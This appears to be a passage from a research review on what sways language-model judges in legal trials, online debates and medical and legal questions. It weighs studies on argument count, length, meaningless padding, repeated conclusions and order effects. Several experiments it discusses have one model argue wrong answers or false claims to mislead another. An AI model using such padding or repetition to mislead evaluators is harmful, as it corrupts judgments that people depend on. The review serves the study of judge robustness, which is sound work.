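In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one submission for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. Most of the models judged the trials twice, once with more reasoning and once with less, which made 20 judge set-ups. All 20 received the same 1,200 trials, so differences between them can't come from the material.

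The quality of the advocate mattered a great deal. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

### How often the side with more arguments won

Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the arguments in every submission. For the win rates below, Suttle and Lillis left out trials in which both sides had the same number. Their p-values imply that 700 to 800 trials per judge remained, so a win rate must differ from 50% by about 3.6 points to be statistically significant. The regression coefficient estimates how much each extra argument changes the log-odds of winning.

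| Judge | Win rate of side with more arguments | p | Regression coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 58.8% | <0.001 | 0.326 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 56.9% | <0.001 | 0.329 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 56.6% | <0.001 | 0.322 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 54.7% | 0.010 | 0.332 | <0.001 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 54.2% | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.014 |
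| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 53.5% | 0.056 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 53.1% | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.074 |
| Magistral Small | 53.1% | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, smaller thinking budget | 52.2% | 0.234 | 0.155 | 0.005 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 52.2% | 0.234 | 0.074 | 0.173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 52.2% | 0.234 | 0.108 | 0.049 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 52.0% | 0.296 | 0.161 | 0.003 |
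| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 52.0% | 0.296 | 0.152 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 51.7% | 0.368 | 0.161 | 0.003 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 50.9% | 0.639 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 49.1% | 0.639 | 0.063 | 0.249 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 48.4% | 0.407 | −0.060 | 0.276 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 45.5% | 0.013 | −0.030 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger thinking budget | 44.7% | 0.003 | −0.146 | 0.008 |
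| Gemini 3 Pro, smaller thinking budget | 42.6% | <0.001 | −0.234 | <0.001 |

The side with more arguments won more often with 15 of the 20 judges, as it did with the human mock jurors. But its win rate differed significantly from 50% for only eight judges. Five of them favoured the side with more arguments (all four Qwen3 set-ups and GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning), and three favoured the side with fewer (both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning).

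Fifteen out of 20 is weaker evidence than it seems because the judges saw the same submissions. If the longer lists happened to contain better arguments, most judges would lean the same way. Among 20 tests, about one should also reach significance by chance. A standard correction lowers the threshold to 0.0025, and only three of the Qwen3 results and the smaller-budget Gemini 3 Pro result remain significant.

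In the regressions, the number of arguments had a significant effect for 12 judges, positive for ten and negative for two. With the Qwen3 coefficients of about 0.33, one more argument multiplies the odds of winning by 1.39, which would raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to 58%. For Gemini 3 Pro with the smaller budget, one more argument would lower that chance from 50% to 44%.

The two methods give different results for some judges. Both Claude Sonnet set-ups favoured more arguments in the regression but had unremarkable win rates, while GPT-5.1 with low reasoning favoured fewer by win rate but showed almost no preference in the regression. The win rate records only which side had more arguments, whereas the regression also uses how many there were, so a few submissions with very long lists could affect the regression more than the win rate. The evidence that GPT-5.1 prefers fewer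 arguments is therefore much weaker than the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro does.

One experiment that deliberately varied the number of arguments also found differences between models. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models try to convince themselves of false claims, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. Telling the model to use many arguments raised the success rate from 44.4% to 47.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 68.1% to 70.4% for Falcon-3-7B, but lowered it from 29.0% to 24.1% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from about 19% to 17% for GPT-4o.

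The rise for Qwen fits the preference its successors showed as judges. But each model both wrote and read the arguments, so LLaMA may have written worse ones when it had to write many.

### What counts as one argument

Two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 of the submissions and agreed on the count for only one submission. Their instructions defined an argument as "a freestanding point which directly supports the overall position being advocated", which people can easily interpret differently. If someone argues that Maya should stay because the man could die and his children would lose their father, that could count as one point or two.

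Because one assistant consistently counted fewer arguments than the other, their disagreement may affect the results less than it seems to. The win rates depend only on which side had more arguments, and two people could agree on that even if one counted in larger units. Suttle then chose one of the two counts for each text as the reference. If he didn't always choose the same assistant's count, the reference mixes two ways of counting.

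Claude's counts had a correlation of 0.55 with the reference, accounting for about 30% of its variation. Random counting errors would usually hide a real effect rather than create one, so the true preferences of Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro could be stronger than the table suggests. Systematic errors are more worrying, because Claude may find more arguments in text that introduces each point clearly, and a judge may prefer such text for its clarity. Claude also counted the arguments in its own submissions, which had the highest average count.

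*Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) reports the same problem. It calls the decision whether to split a longer passage "subjective and highly text-specific", and its annotators agreed less on longer comments. But *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) reports strong agreement when annotators divided citizens' contributions to public consultations into argumentative units, so the difficulty depends on the texts and the instructions.

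Counting arguments is much easier with a fixed list of possible arguments. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) used a list of 243 points on 28 disputed topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. Annotators checked whether a text made a given point, and their agreement was 0.85 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With such a list, annotators don't have to decide how finely to divide the arguments. A padding experiment has the same advantage, because the researcher writes the extra points and knows how many there are.

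### Authors, cases and space

Suttle (2026) explains in *Judge Dread?* that the trials assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge's preference for one advocate must come from what that advocate wrote. But the trials did not randomize the number of arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.3 per submission, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.1, 3.7 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. A judge that disliked Claude's writing, or preferred Gemini's, would therefore seem to prefer fewer arguments.

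Authorship alone probably can't explain the largest effects. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and the smaller budget, the more successful advocate in a pairing won about 62% of the time on average. For authorship alone to produce the 42.6%, the less successful advocate would need to have had more arguments in about 82% of the uneven trials. That is hard to believe for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, whose averages were almost the same. The calculation already accounts for any bias Gemini has toward its own writing.

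The cases themselves are harder to rule out as an explanation. Gemini 3 Pro significantly favoured one party in 11 or 12 of the 15 cases, whichever advocates appeared. If advocates for the other party tended to list more arguments, perhaps because they had no single good one, Gemini would seem to prefer fewer. The significance tests also treat the trials as independent, although the trials all come from the same 15 cases. The data are public, so someone could check whether longer lists won more or less often among submissions for the same side of the same case.

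The word limit also ties the number of arguments to their length. With 300 words, an advocate can give three arguments 100 words each, or five arguments 60 words each, so a judge that favours fewer arguments might only be favouring fuller ones. Padding normally leaves the original argument intact and makes the text longer, whereas under this limit each added argument leaves less room for the others.

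Suttle and Lillis also did not measure how strong the extra arguments were, which would be difficult. They asked two law graduates which of two submissions for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both graduates chose GPT-5.1's submissions most often, as the judge models did, but only the judge models ranked GPT-4o last.

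Content did have some effect on the judges. In separate trials, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each competed against itself, writing one submission after seeing the real arguments and the other without seeing them. The better-informed submission won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%.

### Types of argument and the order of the two sides

Claude also labelled the first, last and main argument in each submission as one of four types. Textual arguments are based on the wording of the law, purposive ones on its aims, systemic ones on how it fits with other law, and precedent ones on earlier decisions. Claude's labels matched the reference labels for 70% of first arguments, 60% of last ones and 50% of main ones. But in most of the disagreements that Suttle and Lillis reviewed, both labels were reasonable.

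Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law did best. Across all the judges, the odds of winning were about 35% lower when the main argument was purposive. The odds were about 26% higher for submissions that opened with precedent than for those that opened with text, and about 22% higher for submissions that closed with a systemic argument than for those that closed with text. However, submissions that opened with precedent did worse before the Gemini 3 Pro judges and GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning.

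Suttle and Lillis warn against reading these results as advice. An advocate can cite a strong precedent only if one exists, and may turn to the law's purpose when nothing better is available. The results are also little help in deciding where to put a weak point, because an argument's type is not a measure of its strength.

Using several types of argument made little difference. For 15 of the 20 judges, submissions with at least two types among their first, last and main arguments won slightly more often than expected, but the largest increase was 3.8% and only three of the increases were significant. If judges strongly penalized repeating the same kind of point, variety should have helped more.

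The order of the two sides had a larger effect. Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their submissions in reverse order. The winner changed in 11% of trials judged by either set-up of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had replaced Gemini 3 Pro by then, and in 58% of those judged by GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

Some of these verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the cases without any submissions, it gave its usual verdict about 90% of the time. At that rate, two runs of the same prompt would disagree between 10% and 18% of the time, depending on how the unusual verdicts were spread across cases. By the same calculation, chance could account for all the changes in five of the 20 set-ups, including both of Gemini's. In the other 15, the order seems to have mattered, although verdicts might also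 vary more from run to run when a judge has two opposing submissions to weigh.

Most of the changes did not come from a consistent preference for one position. The paper's text lists eight judges with such a bias, but its table supports only seven, of which two favoured the side presented first and five favoured the second. The eighth, Gemini, chose the first side 51.3% of the time, which is well within what chance would produce. These tests reversed whole submissions, so they can't show whether an advocate should put a weak point before or after a strong one.

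### A preference for fewer arguments and the dilution effect

Averaging predicts Gemini 3 Pro's preference if the extra arguments were weak, and Qwen's if they were strong. Without a measure of their strength, Gemini's results can't confirm averaging and Qwen's can't refute it.

The judges were also told that the submissions came from opposing parties, which was a reason to treat a long list with suspicion. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, described this reaction in his own profession. In *Advocacy Before the United States Supreme Court*, Jackson (1951) warned that alleging more and more mistakes by a lower court will "dilute and weaken a good case". He thought that a long list suggests a lack of confidence in any one item.

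*The "Dilution" Effect and Sharper Advocacy* (Epstein, 2024) links this sort of advice to the experiments on drug advertisements, but notes that a well-known version of it rests on one judge's experience rather than data. Lawyers in death-penalty appeals ignore the advice because they can't predict which claim will interest the court.

The available data on human judges don't support it either. *Testing — and Mostly Rejecting — the Folk Wisdom of the Effective Appellate Brief* (Morrison and Darby, 2019) examined every case that led to an opinion from one federal appeals court in 2016. SoCal Appellate's *Does appellate folk wisdom hold up?* (2018) reports that the number of issues in a brief did not significantly predict success. *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* (Samaha, Heise and Sisk, 2020) found no evidence that short briefs persuade better. But lawyers consider the strength of their case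 when deciding how many issues to raise, so these studies can't isolate the effect of adding one. An issue on appeal is also a separate ground for overturning a decision, whereas Suttle and Lillis counted points in favour of one outcome.

Adding weak arguments to these submissions without shortening the rest would test dilution directly, but the effect would be easier to detect in models that submissions often sway. In another experiment, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge for a verdict without submissions, then showed it one of GPT-5.1's submissions for the other side. Qwen3-32B changed its verdict 93% of the time with thinking and 81% without, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 7% or 11% of the time, depending on its thinking budget. Even if a weak argument cancelled half of a submission's effect on Gemini, the rate would fall by only about 4 to 6 percentage points, which would take several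 hundred trials to detect.

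## Longer, repetitive and shallow arguments judged by language models

Without a word limit like the one in the court cases, padding makes an argument longer, and a model may respond to the length itself. The content of the added text should matter too. Maya's defender could double the length of her case by pointing out that nobody else is there to help, by restating that the man might die, or by listing five small advantages of missing lunch. The new reason strengthens the case, the restatement adds nothing, and the list adds very little. Studies of length often don't separate these three kinds of addition.

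### Longer replies in online debates

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who changes their mind marks the successful reply with a delta symbol. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, where one reply in each pair had a delta and the other did not. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, to play the poster and say whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

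They related success to nine features of the posts and replies, and reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is how much the odds of success multiply when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same, so a ratio of 1 means no association. Reply length had the strongest positive association, with a ratio of 1.46 for people and 1.36 for models. The unit is presumably one standard deviation, because a single extra word could hardly matter that much. For a reply with an even chance of success, one more unit of length corresponds to a 59% chance with people and 58% with models.

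Replies that shared fewer words with the original post did better with people (odds ratio 1.15) but worse with models (0.91). These ratios would change an even chance of success to 53% with people and 48% with models.

The measure captures how much a reply overlaps with the post it answers, not how much the reply repeats itself, so this result may not mean that models prefer repetition to new ideas. A reply could make one point five times and still share few words with the post. An irrelevant sentence, such as one about a green door, would also reduce the overlap. The models may have undervalued new reasons or sensibly discounted digressions.

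The correlation with length may also reflect better arguments, since people who write long replies probably know more about the topic and give more reasons. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility had the highest success rates, 57% with people and 66% with models, and they were probably longer than average. The regression controlled for links and formatting but not for the number or strength of the arguments, so it doesn't show whether the same reply would have done better with padding.

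Models were also less likely to change their view when the original post, which states the position being challenged, was longer, with a ratio of 0.83 compared with 0.95 for people. The length itself may make models harder to persuade, or longer posts may just contain better arguments.

The task was only partly moral, since about 45% of the posts made value claims, a category that also covers merit and importance. Models agreed with people at about the same rate on claims of value, fact and policy, but that comparison did not isolate the effect of length.

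### Making one argument longer

Experiments that change the length of an argument avoid some of these problems. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model try to change another's answer and capped the persuader's tokens. Higher caps produced longer arguments, which were usually more persuasive, though extra length sometimes brought little or no gain. The pattern was clearest on MMLU, a factual multiple-choice test, where the persuader defended a wrong answer. The researchers also used 1,000 opinion claims but did not report results for moral ones.

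A token cap changes an argument's content as well as its length, because a persuader with 500 tokens can include examples and reasons that it would have to leave out at 50.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues had a model answer questions after reading five other agents' answers. Four of the agents tried to answer correctly, while the fifth was told to defend a wrong answer. The researchers lengthened the fifth agent's rationale from one sentence to three paragraphs. The table shows the accuracy of the model that made the final decision, for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

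| Questions | 7B, one sentence | 7B, three paragraphs | 14B, one sentence | 14B, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, answer in the text | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| Race, answer in the text | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| Gender, answer not in the text | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Race, answer not in the text | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Exam questions, science and maths | 35.5% | 33.5% | 42.8% | 42.5% |
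| Exam questions, social science | 55.5% | 54.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Exam questions, humanities | 38.0% | 35.3% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| Exam questions, other subjects | 35.0% | 33.3% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| Whether a task needs a tool | 57.8% | 56.9% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Which tool to use | 73.8% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

Accuracy fell in every row for both models, but mostly by very little. The drops on exam questions could easily be due to chance, since each group had only 200 to 600 questions. In social science, a one-point drop means two fewer correct answers.

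The larger model had the two large falls, of 9.5 and 10.2 points, on questions about gender and race whose answers were in the text. On those questions, the wrong agent's rationale had grown from about 55 words to about 250. When the text did not contain the answer, the same model's score hardly changed.

One possible reason is that the correct answer in those cases was "unknown", so the wrong agent had to name someone without evidence. When the text did contain the answer, the wrong agent could sometimes claim that it didn't. In one example, it argued for five sentences that there was not enough information to tell who gave counselling at a crisis centre, and the model agreed. A long argument may work best when it only has to create doubt, but one example is weak evidence for this.

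Ko and colleagues suggest that one long-winded agent can lower a model's accuracy as much as a larger group of wrong agents. This fits the smaller model, whose accuracy on the answerable gender questions fell to 73.7% when a second wrong agent replaced a correct one, about the same as with one long rationale. But the larger model's accuracy fell further with a second wrong agent (65.1%) than with one long rationale (71.9%).

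None of these questions was about morality. The ones about gender and race tested for social bias, but the correct answer depended on what the text said. The agent arguing for the wrong answer was also allowed to use fictional sources, so three paragraphs gave it room for more invented evidence. The experiment shows that a longer case for a wrong answer can be more persuasive, but it doesn't show that padding makes an argument more persuasive.

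### Adding text with no meaning

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes much closer to isolating the effect of length. The persuader, Hunyuan-7B, reasoned in writing before arguing for a wrong answer to an MMLU question that the listener, Qwen2.5-7B, had already answered correctly. The researchers kept the argument but replaced the reasoning that accompanied it. The replacements included padding symbols, which normally fill unused space in a model's input, randomly chosen tokens, and another model's reasoning. All except the other model's reasoning were as long as the original reasoning, which averaged 362 tokens.

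| Text sent with the argument | Listener adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Padding symbols | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning | 32.4% |

A padding experiment needs to hold one argument fixed and add text to it. Here, meaningless text raised agreement by 15 or 16 points, the opposite of dilution. Agreement rose with the amount of padding, from 47.0% with 20 symbols to 55.6% with 200 and 67.8% with 1,000.

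Disruption could explain the rise if the meaningless text made the listener copy the persuader's answer instead of guessing. If the listener copied the letter that the persuader had named in 30% of its answers, the rate would rise from 46.3% to about 62%. Averaging predicts a fall, because neutral text should weaken the argument. Random guessing would also lower the rate, because a listener that guessed among four options would choose the persuader's answer 25% of the time.

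The researchers attribute the result to models mistaking length for quality. The experiment can't distinguish this from copying, and it used only one small model as the listener. The correct answer was always option A, and the persuader's answer was always option D. When the researchers swapped the two letters in a separate test, the rates changed but the pattern of differences between models stayed the same.

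Strings of random tokens are also an unusual kind of padding. A model can understand a sentence like "The restaurant has a green door" and recognise it as irrelevant, so such a sentence could have a quite different effect. The result is good evidence that extra text can make a small model give in, but much weaker evidence that irrelevant points can.

Reasoning from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowered agreement by 14 points, which the researchers attributed to flaws or contradictions in that reasoning. Gemini may have detected that the answer it had to defend was wrong and given the listener an argument against it. In that case, the drop in agreement would not be due to dilution.

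### Restating the conclusion

Repeating the conclusion persuaded the listener more often than reasoning did, but the number of repetitions made little difference. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues kept the total length at 362 tokens and mixed the conclusion with padding symbols. Padding symbols alone had persuaded the listener 62.3% of the time. Stating the conclusion once at the start raised the rate to 73.4%, and stating it ten times raised it to 74.1%. Putting the repeated conclusion at the start, middle or end changed the rate by at most 2 points.

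In a case study of the same listener's internal workings, each token of the conclusion received about 20 times as much attention in the final layer as each token of the explanation. When the researchers hid the key tokens of the conclusion, the argument no longer persuaded the listener. This may be because the conclusion names the answer the persuader wants, and hiding it left the listener without an answer to copy. A moral conclusion such as "Maya should break her promise" gives a model less to copy if the choices are only "yes" and "no".

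Restating the reasons is closer to what people usually do when they pad an argument. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models acting as judges, which chose the better of two answers to a question. Another model, instructed not to add any information, lengthened the worse answer with on-topic but redundant sentences. The researchers then measured how consistent the judges' verdicts were.

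The judge, Qwen3-4B, had a consistency of 73.9% when it answered immediately and 83.5% when it reasoned first. Most of the inconsistency came from difficult chat questions, where consistency was 59.5% without reasoning and 71.9% with it. On reasoning tasks, which included maths and programming, the figures were 88.3% and 95.1%.

These figures include some chance variation because the judge sampled its answers at random. In the same study, the researchers also left the answers unchanged and added an irrelevant remark that one of the assistants volunteered at an animal shelter. On the same two kinds of question, consistency after this remark averaged 84.3% without reasoning and 92.8% with reasoning. Consistency was therefore about 10 percentage points lower after restatement than after the irrelevant remark, although restatement also added more text.

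The consistency measure doesn't show which way a verdict changed, so some verdicts may have turned against the longer answer. Without reasoning, the judge was right only 60% of the time on the difficult chat questions, so many of its verdicts there were probably close to guesses. The researchers padded the worse answer. To test dilution, they would have needed to pad the better one and check whether it lost more often. The questions came from a general benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning tasks, and neither of the two kinds used here was about morality.

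Reasoning also helped the listeners in *Reasoning or Rambling?* resist wrong answers. On factual questions, it lowered persuasion by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader sent only its argument and 10.4 points when the persuader also sent its reasoning. Models that reason before answering may therefore be harder to sway with extra text, at least when they already know the answer.

### Many shallow points

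Ju and colleagues had models try to convince themselves of false claims. They compared the instruction to use many arguments with ten other strategies, including repetition and an instruction to give good arguments. The table gives success rates, with each strategy's rank among the eleven in brackets. The GPT-4o figures are averages across four subjects, weighted by the number of claims.

| Model | No strategy | Argument quantity | Repetition | Argument quality |
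|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.4% | 47.5% (3rd) | 55.3% (1st) | 41.1% (9th) |
| Falcon-3-7B | 68.1% | 70.4% (5th) | 73.1% (3rd) | 64.6% (9th) |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 17.0% (7th) | 22.9% (2nd) | 16.6% (8th) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 24.1% (8th) | 26.0% (6th) | 31.5% (5th) |

Asking for many arguments was a mediocre strategy, and repetition beat it with every model. The most reliable strategy was the "fluency effect", which came first or second every time and is named after people's tendency to believe what is easy to take in.

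Quantity did better than quality with three of the models, though only narrowly with GPT-4o. The claims were false, so good arguments for them were hard to find, and a model that tried to write some may have produced weak ones. The result therefore doesn't show that models prefer many bad arguments to a few good ones. Moral claims are different because there can be good reasons on both sides.

In one published example, GPT-4o accepted that the official language of the Royal Society of British Artists was Thai after reading shallow arguments that Thai has a rich history, that the choice would attract members from Southeast Asia and that it might bring in sponsorship from Thai companies. These points might be reasons for the society to adopt Thai, but they are irrelevant to whether it had done so. The same strategy failed to convince GPT-4o that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris.

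Results also varied by subject. With LLaMA, asking for many arguments lowered the success rate on claims about people from 35.1% to 22.1% but raised it on claims about places from 22.5% to 27.4%. Since the effect reversed between two kinds of factual claim, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to ethics.

The strategy also made shallow points the whole case for the claim instead of adding them to a strong argument, so these results can't show whether adding a few trivial advantages of missing lunch would weaken the point about the man's life.

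### Telling weak arguments from strong ones

A judge has to recognise a weak point to discount it. If a model could not tell that the friend's book matters less than the man's life, it would count both as good reasons, and padding the argument would make the model agree with it more.

Recognising that a reason is weak isn't enough to prevent dilution. If the judge averages the reasons, the book lowers agreement because the judge sees that it is a weak one. To avoid this, the judge must also give the book very little weight, or add its small value to the total instead of averaging it in.

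Models seem able to rank arguments when the difference in quality is clear. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested two versions of Gemma-4 on 15,000 pairs of arguments on the same topics. People had already rated the quality of each argument. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it favoured the same argument both times.

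| | Smaller judge (4B) | Larger judge (31B) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched people's preference, near-ties | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Matched people's preference, clear differences | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Matched people's preference, all pairs with a verdict | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Pairs without a consistent verdict | 33.5% | 10.7% |

The two judges look almost equally good if we exclude the pairs they left unresolved. Across all pairs, the smaller one consistently chose the argument that people preferred only about 52% of the time, compared with 72% for the larger one. Even when people had a clear preference, switching the order of the arguments reversed the smaller judge's choice 22.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the larger one. A small model could therefore recognize a weak argument but still be too inconsistent to discount it reliably.

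On another set of arguments, the larger judge also agreed with each of three experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another.

These were general debate arguments rather than moral ones. The difference between the book and the man's life is surely clear, so a large model should have no trouble ranking them. It is harder to predict how a model would rank padding that is only slightly weaker than the main argument, because both judges were close to guessing when the difference was small.

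The ChangeMyView results are less encouraging. The eight models were right only 54% to 59% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time because half of the replies had succeeded. But Chen and colleagues measured whether a reply changed one person's mind, which is harder to predict than argument quality. A weaker argument may succeed because it touches on something that matters to that person, and a model could not predict this from the post.

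Ranking arguments well doesn't guarantee good moral judgment either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model on moral dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments it rated highest itself. They subtracted points for length because model judges tend to favour longer answers. When it reached a consistent verdict, the trained model was as good as before at choosing the argument people preferred. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted users' framing of their problems slightly more often.

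Another difficulty is that the judges compared two separate arguments and knew they were judging quality. Someone who asks a model whether Maya did the right thing mentions the book and the man's life together, and doesn't tell the model to judge the quality of each reason. The model may not rank the two reasons, even if it is able to.

Asking a language model judge to check each point might help. Zhao and colleagues told listener models to identify any misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the persuader's message and explain why these should not affect the answer. This made several models harder to persuade. Similarly, Kemmelmeier found that people stopped diluting their judgments only when they actively removed the useless items.

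But the instructions also warned the listener that the other participant might be persuasive and wrong, and the persuader was always wrong. The listeners may simply have become more suspicious of everything it wrote, including any good points. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt can block useful changes of mind. One could test this by giving the same instructions to a listener reading a sound argument with a few irrelevant sentences, and seeing whether the sound part still persuades.

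## Repeated and irrelevant material in medical and legal questions, and where it is placed

Most of the studies of moral questions added one kind of text in one place. Studies of medical and legal questions have varied both the kind of text and its position. Their questions have correct answers, which moral questions may not, so the results apply only loosely to ethics. The results can still show whether a model responds differently to repeated and irrelevant facts, and whether the position of the extra text matters.

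### Repeated facts and remarks about the weather

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, built a test called MedEVM from 1,050 published medical cases. A model receives ten possible diagnoses, then the facts of the case one at a time, about 26 in all. After each fact, it either waits for the next one or commits to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

The researchers paused cases at several points and continued each one in two ways. One version repeated an earlier fact, and the other added an irrelevant statement such as "The weather is sunny today." Across nine models, the next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. For example, a model could give two different diagnoses, or give a diagnosis in one version and decide to wait in the other.

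This compares two kinds of padding, so it doesn't show which one changed the response. Feng and colleagues also compared padded cases with the originals for five models. The table shows how often the final outcome changed, and how often each model reached the end of an original case without giving a diagnosis.

| Model | Repeated fact | Reworded fact | Irrelevant text | No diagnosis in original case |
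|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.7% | 8.3% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.3% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 16.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 21.6% | 20.7% | 18.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7% | 29.0% | 27.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 31.5% | 30.6% | 59.8% |

The kind of padding made little difference to these rates, which suggests that padding disrupted the models regardless of its content. Giving the ten diagnoses different letters also changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes, although the letters provide no evidence. But similar rates could result from opposite effects, for example if repetition made a model commit sooner and irrelevant text made it wait. The two models with the most changes also gave no diagnosis most often, so many of their changes may have been between answering and not answering.

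Feng and colleagues measured the probability of each diagnosis before and after these insertions, but they don't report whether the correct diagnosis became more or less probable, so we can't tell from MedEVM whether padding diluted the evidence. Redundant evidence rarely changed the estimates in the earlier study of clinical risk, so the probability estimates of the models in MedEVM may have changed less than their decisions.

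A checking procedure removed most of the changes. It gave the model reference material on how to tell the diagnoses apart, then used a second call in which the model had to support each proposed diagnosis with exact quotations from the patient's record. The outcome then changed in only 1.1% to 3.8% of the padded cases. However, the procedure also made the models much more likely to give a diagnosis at all, which may explain part of the improvement.

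### A closer match to the dilution experiments

Nobody seems to have tested language models with Shanteau's beads or the descriptions of Robert the student. The nearest equivalent is an experiment with medical scoring systems in *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026). One of these systems, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A score of two or more means high risk.

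The models saw one case with enough information for a verdict and one without, and had to say which had enough. For example, an 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the missing facts can't change the verdict. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could have one to four points, so the verdict depends on the missing facts.

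The researchers then added to one of the two cases either a relevant fact that left the correct answer unchanged or an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as "Family history included maternal osteoarthritis." They took the error rate when the text was in the unsettled case and subtracted the error rate when it was in the settled one. A positive result means the text drew the model towards the case containing it, and a negative result means it pushed the model away. If the text disrupted the model in a way that raised both error rates equally, the result would be zero.

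The table gives these differences in percentage points, calculated from the published error rates on 120 pairs. In each cell, the first figure is without reasoning and the second is with the most reasoning tested.

| Model | Relevant fact | One irrelevant sentence | Irrelevant text, making the case four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +29.2 / +3.3 | −20.8 / 0.0 | −23.3 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +16.7 / +19.2 | −16.7 / −0.8 | −34.2 / −8.3 |
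| Qwen3.5-27B | +26.7 / +19.2 | −35.8 / −10.0 | −68.3 / −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +8.3 / +13.3 | −34.2 / +2.5 | −66.7 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +14.2 / +18.3 | −19.2 / −4.2 | −56.7 / −7.5 |

When models answer without reasoning, irrelevant text seems to dilute the evidence. They treated a case that settled the question as less conclusive when it also mentioned a relative's osteoarthritis, and longer additions had a larger effect. Reasoning removed most of this effect.

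Relevant facts had the opposite effect, which remained large in four of the five models when they used reasoning. GPT-5.5 made too few errors with reasoning to tell whether the effect persisted. If moral arguments work the same way, mentioning the green door might make Maya's case look less complete to a model that answers without reasoning, while mentioning the friend's book might make it look more complete.

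That assumption is doubtful. The models judged whether a case contained enough information, which is different from judging how strongly it supports a conclusion. The relevant fact also gave them some reason to prefer the wrong case, because learning that the second patient is 68 narrows the possible scores from 1–4 to 1–3. And without reasoning, the models chose the wrong case in 34% to 43% of the unpadded pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so a small nudge could easily have changed their answers.

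### The same facts in a different order

Feng and colleagues also reordered the facts in each MedEVM case without adding any. Other models had marked the point at which the facts first ruled out every diagnosis but one, and the researchers shuffled only the facts before it. A model that waited until that point to answer would therefore have had the same information in either order. Shuffling changed 29.0% to 52.9% of the outcomes, depending on the model.

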